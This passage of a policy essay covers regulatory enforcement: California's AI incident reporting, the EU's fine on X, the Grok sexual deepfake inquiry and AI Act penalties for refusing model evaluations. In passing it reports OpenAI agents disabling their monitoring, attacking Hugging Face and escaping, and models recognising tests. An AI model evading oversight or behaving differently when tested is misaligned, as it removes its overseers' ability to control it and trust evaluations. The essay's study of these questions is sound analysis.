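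American aviation has used this kind of leniency for decades. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they report it within 10 days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to seek fines for an incident that a developer reported promptly and fully, unless the developer was reckless or the incident seriously harmed other people. Under these terms, OpenAI might still have faced fines for the attack on Hugging Face, but not for telling the public that its agents had disabled its monitoring.

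Such a promise should cover fines but not safety measures. If a report shows that a test environment leaks, the regulator must be able to order the developer to stop using it until the leak is fixed. Developers will dislike this too, because a halt can cost more than a fine. The regulator can reduce the cost by limiting the order to the faulty environment and lifting it as soon as the developer shows that the fix works.

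Confidential reporting, which SB 53 already provides for, would also make companies more willing to describe their failures. But it leaves outsiders knowing less about the danger and unable to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The state could keep most of the benefit of confidentiality by publishing the technical lesson from each incident quickly and naming the developer only after it has fixed the fault. Requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents would also help, because a developer that loses control of hundreds of agents may now have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. California therefore learns about most such failures only if the developer volunteers the information, a victim complains or the attorney general starts an investigation.

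## European Union: the fine on X and the AI Act's information duties

California sued OpenAI over its dangerous testing about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, took longer to act against Elon Musk's social media platform X. In December 2023 it began investigating whether X did enough about illegal posts, among other matters. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for using misleading badges, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and refusing to give researchers data. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

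### Breaches that outsiders could check

Before Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, a blue badge meant that staff had checked who was behind a well-known account. From November 2022 anyone could buy one. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out the evidence that this change misled people. Screenshots showed that the badge had hardly changed since 2009, and that X still described the accounts as "verified". From X's figures on applications and staff, the Commission calculated that reviewers spent at most about 79 seconds per account on average. In an independent survey, more than half of respondents wrongly thought that the badge still required proof of identity. X had acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might misunderstand the badge.

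The DSA also requires a searchable archive of advertisements, so that outsiders can look for scams or hidden political campaigns. Users of X's archive had to name one advertiser and one country per search, so they couldn't use it to find advertisers they didn't already know about. It was also slow. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the user's browser had to check for results 100 times, at two-second intervals, even if there were none. Each report therefore took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and checking 100 advertisers in all 27 EU countries, one report at a time, would take 150 hours. French researchers searched the archive for 250 advertisements that X had shown to users and found only 58 percent of them.

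Large platforms must give qualified researchers access to public data to study risks in the EU. According to Fabbri, X had rejected 95.8 percent of applications by May 2024. It had given access to 12 researchers, whereas Twitter had given thousands free access. X rejected some applicants only because they worked outside the EU, although their projects studied risks inside it. Most of this evidence came from X's own application records.

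| Ground | Harm the Commission identified | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading badges | Users trusted accounts that nobody had properly checked, including some run by fraudsters | €45 million |
| Inadequate advertising archive | The public and regulators could not examine advertising on X | €35 million |
| Blocked data access | Researchers could not study the platform's risks | €40 million |

The Commission called these breaches "self-explanatory". Fabbri adds that researchers could in principle have reached the same results without confidential information. But X still disputed what the law required, arguing that nobody had defined "searchable" and that independent auditors had found its archive compliant. The Commission answered that it did not have to accept an audit at face value, which was reasonable, since its own staff had timed the searches.

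The badges were close to a core harm, because fraudsters could buy one and impersonate a business. The other two breaches were proxies, which the Commission called procedural and said harmed users only indirectly. But it treated the obstruction of researchers as more serious, because this made X's other duties harder to enforce.

The Commission reduced the fines because the law was new, but did not show how it set the three amounts. American prosecutors at least started from the bribes Siemens had paid and the training costs Boeing had avoided. Without a calculation, it is harder to answer critics who call the fine disproportionate. The fine averages about €4.4 million for each of the 27 months the breaches lasted, which the Commission itself considered small compared with the turnover of Musk's businesses.

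The orders that came with the fine may have mattered more. X had to correct the breaches or face penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026.

### The slower inquiry into illegal content

The Commission reached preliminary findings on the three grounds in July 2024, less than seven months after it opened the case. Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* notes that the Commission left open whether X had also broken the rules on illegal content and information manipulation. The fine did not settle those questions either.

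The charges over illegal content are harder to prove because the DSA does not make a platform liable for every illegal post. The Commission has to show that X failed to assess the risk diligently or to take reasonable and effective steps against it. Some illegal posts will get past any moderation system, so the two sides can argue at length about how many a good system would catch. Outside researchers could help to answer that by measuring how many illegal posts stay up and for how long, but X shut them out, which also made the larger case harder to prove.

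The case against Meta shows a similar delay. The Commission opened it in April 2024, and in October 2025 preliminarily found that Meta had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain data. It did not reach preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram until December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A few weeks earlier it had reached similar findings about TikTok's recommendations, which it thinks draw users into harmful "rabbit holes". The Commission does pursue core harms, but it tends to reach findings on them a year or more after its findings on information duties.

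### The accusation of censorship

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the Commission's reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship" (Jackson and Szóka, 2026, *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*). The committee had begun its inquiry into the DSA in August 2024, when Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, warned X about its legal duties before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). The committee described the warning as a threat of retaliation.

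The Commission replied that the fine was about transparency, not speech. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on all three grounds a month before Breton's warning, so the interview can't explain the charges. X could also comply with every part of the decision without removing any posts. Jackson and Szóka add that the DSA gives the Commission no power to punish lawful speech, and that the badges would probably count as deceptive under American law too.

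The accusation is not absurd, though. The DSA also requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", and a cautious company might do so by hiding lawful opinions. The investigation of X covered information manipulation from the start. Someone who already believed that the Commission wanted to control political speech would see the fine as a pretext. The same fine could have resulted from a genuine transparency case or from a pretextual one.

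The Commission made the suspicion worse by keeping its reasons secret. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the House committee obtained the decision by subpoena and released it in January 2026, presenting it as a "secret censorship decision". A Commission spokesman told Tech Policy Press that officials first had to check the document for confidential information. The Commission published it that May, more than five months after imposing the fine, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). An agency that expects accusations of bad faith should have a public version ready on the day it announces a penalty.

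The American government also retaliated. In December 2025 the State Department announced entry bans on Breton and four Europeans from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's case for annulling the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Justice Department official who accused the Commission of reaching companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission had kept the charges narrow, but it gave its opponents this second argument, separate from censorship, by imposing the fine jointly on X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Musk personally, which it treated as a single business.

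The narrow grounds will probably help the Commission in court, where X has to explain a 200-second delay and its own rejection letters instead of debating the limits of free speech. They did little to protect the Commission politically, because its critics attacked its motive, not its evidence. They also left people worried about illegal posts waiting for an answer. But the Commission had said from the beginning that it was investigating illegal content, and it kept that inquiry open, so it is hard to call the fine evasive. The fine would look more evasive if the Commission never decided the larger questions.

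### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample. X had earlier sued the group over its research, and the group's head was among those covered by the American entry bans. Much of the public evidence about the scale of the harm therefore came from the kind of outside group that the data access rules are meant to help.

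On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that House Republicans called this inquiry a pretext too. That claim is much less plausible than their complaint about the fine, because sexual images of children are also illegal in the United States and here the Commission is openly investigating the harm it says it cares about.

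One part of the case should be easy to prove. A large platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, which the reports also had to cover, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

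Establishing what safeguards X should have had will take longer. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That looks careless for a product with tens of millions of users, but the Commission still has to show which precautions were missing and that they would have worked. In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, which should preserve the evidence.

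The inquiry was still pending on December 3, 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission is now investigating the core harm, but so far it has punished only proxy violations. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that journalists had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, despite restrictions that its developer, xAI, had announced in January. An order about Grok on X might not cover images that people make on Grok's own site.

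The Commission could fine X for the missing risk assessment now and decide on the safeguards later. The missing assessment would also be a proxy for the main harm, but a much closer one than a missing badge check, because a proper assessment might have led X to fix the problem before launch. Officials might treat the fine as the end of the matter, but they could avoid this by announcing a date for the second decision.

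Vergnolle also doubts whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as her article. The ban forbids the harmful tool itself, so a regulator can act without having to criticise a company's risk reports, but it needs enforcement as much as a reporting duty does.

### What the AI Act can punish

The AI Act applies to companies, such as xAI, that build general-purpose AI models used in the EU. All of them must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documents, though the Act exempts many open-source developers from this. Developers of models with "systemic risk", mostly models trained with more compute than the EU's threshold, must also test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August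 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. This power took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did.

| Ground for a fine | What the Commission has to prove |
|---|---|
| Breaking a duty in the Act | For a missing document, only that it is missing. For poor risk reduction, that the developer should have done more |
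| Ignoring a request for information, or giving a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer | The request, and the answer compared with the developer's records |
| Failing to take a measure that the Commission has requested, such as adding a safeguard or withdrawing a model | The request, and what the developer did |
| Refusing access to a model for an evaluation | The request and the refusal |

The maximum fine for each of the four is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

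The DSA caps fines at 6 percent of turnover for breaking a main duty but at only 1 percent for giving false information or refusing an inspection. A platform with €20 billion in turnover that expected an inspection to reveal a serious breach could therefore save up to €1 billion by refusing it, if the inspectors had no other way to prove the breach. The AI Act removes that particular incentive. In Britain, drivers likewise face the same maximum sentence for refusing to give a breath sample as for failing the test.

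In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for wrongly telling merger officials that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those on WhatsApp. The Commission accepted that the false answer had not changed its decision to approve the merger, but fined Facebook anyway because officials have to rely on what companies tell them. A developer that misreports a test result could expect similar treatment even if its model turned out to be safe.

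The Commission does not appear to have announced any proceedings under Article 101 by early December 2026, four months after its power to fine under that article began. It is too soon to call the Commission inactive, since even the simple part of the X case took seven months to reach preliminary findings. A court annulled an Italian authority's privacy fine on OpenAI, but the Commission has a clearer right to act because the AI Act gives it sole power over developers of general-purpose models.

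### Penalties for refusing access

A penalty for refusing access can help a regulator find out whether a model is dangerous, because a developer that gives in has to hand over the model, and the regulator can then test it for the core harm. Penalties for most other proxy violations don't help with this. For example, fining a developer for a missing record doesn't produce the record.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can first ask for documents. If these are not enough to judge the developer's compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk.

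Moore's objection that proxies evade the standard of proof is weak here, because the penalty is only for refusing the Commission's request, and the Commission still has to prove any danger with evidence from the model. Enforcement should also lose little legitimacy, because the Commission must state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it, so the charge will match what the Commission suspects.

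Developers might object that they are being made to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), a price-fixing case, the EU's highest court held that the Commission could make a company hand over documents that proved a breach, but could not make it admit to one. A model is more like a document than a confession, so the court would probably allow a demand for access to a model, though it has not yet ruled on one under the AI Act.

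A fine may still be too small to make a developer cooperate. Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an evaluation will lead the Commission to withdraw its model, at a cost of €5 billion. Cooperating would cost it €2.5 billion on average, while refusing would cost at most €600 million. Article 101 has no daily penalties like those that X faced. But the Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and the Act does not expressly require it to complete an evaluation first. If a court accepted that this was proportionate, the Commission could keep a model off the market until the developer allowed the test, and the developer would then save nothing by refusing.

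A developer can also grant access that is nearly useless. X gave its few approved researchers a tenth of the data that Twitter had offered, and only for six months. An AI developer might limit the number of questions evaluators can ask, or give them a more cautious version of the model than it uses internally. The Commission should therefore specify the version, the amount of use and the internal logs it needs, and treat a serious shortfall as a refusal.

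Even full access will not settle every dispute, because models can recognise tests and experts can disagree about the results. Evaluators would learn more if they could also examine records of the model's ordinary use, or run it without its usual safeguards. But the records contain users' private conversations, and a model without safeguards could do damage if it escaped, as OpenAI's agents did. The Commission would have to protect the data and isolate the model at least as carefully as it expects developers to.
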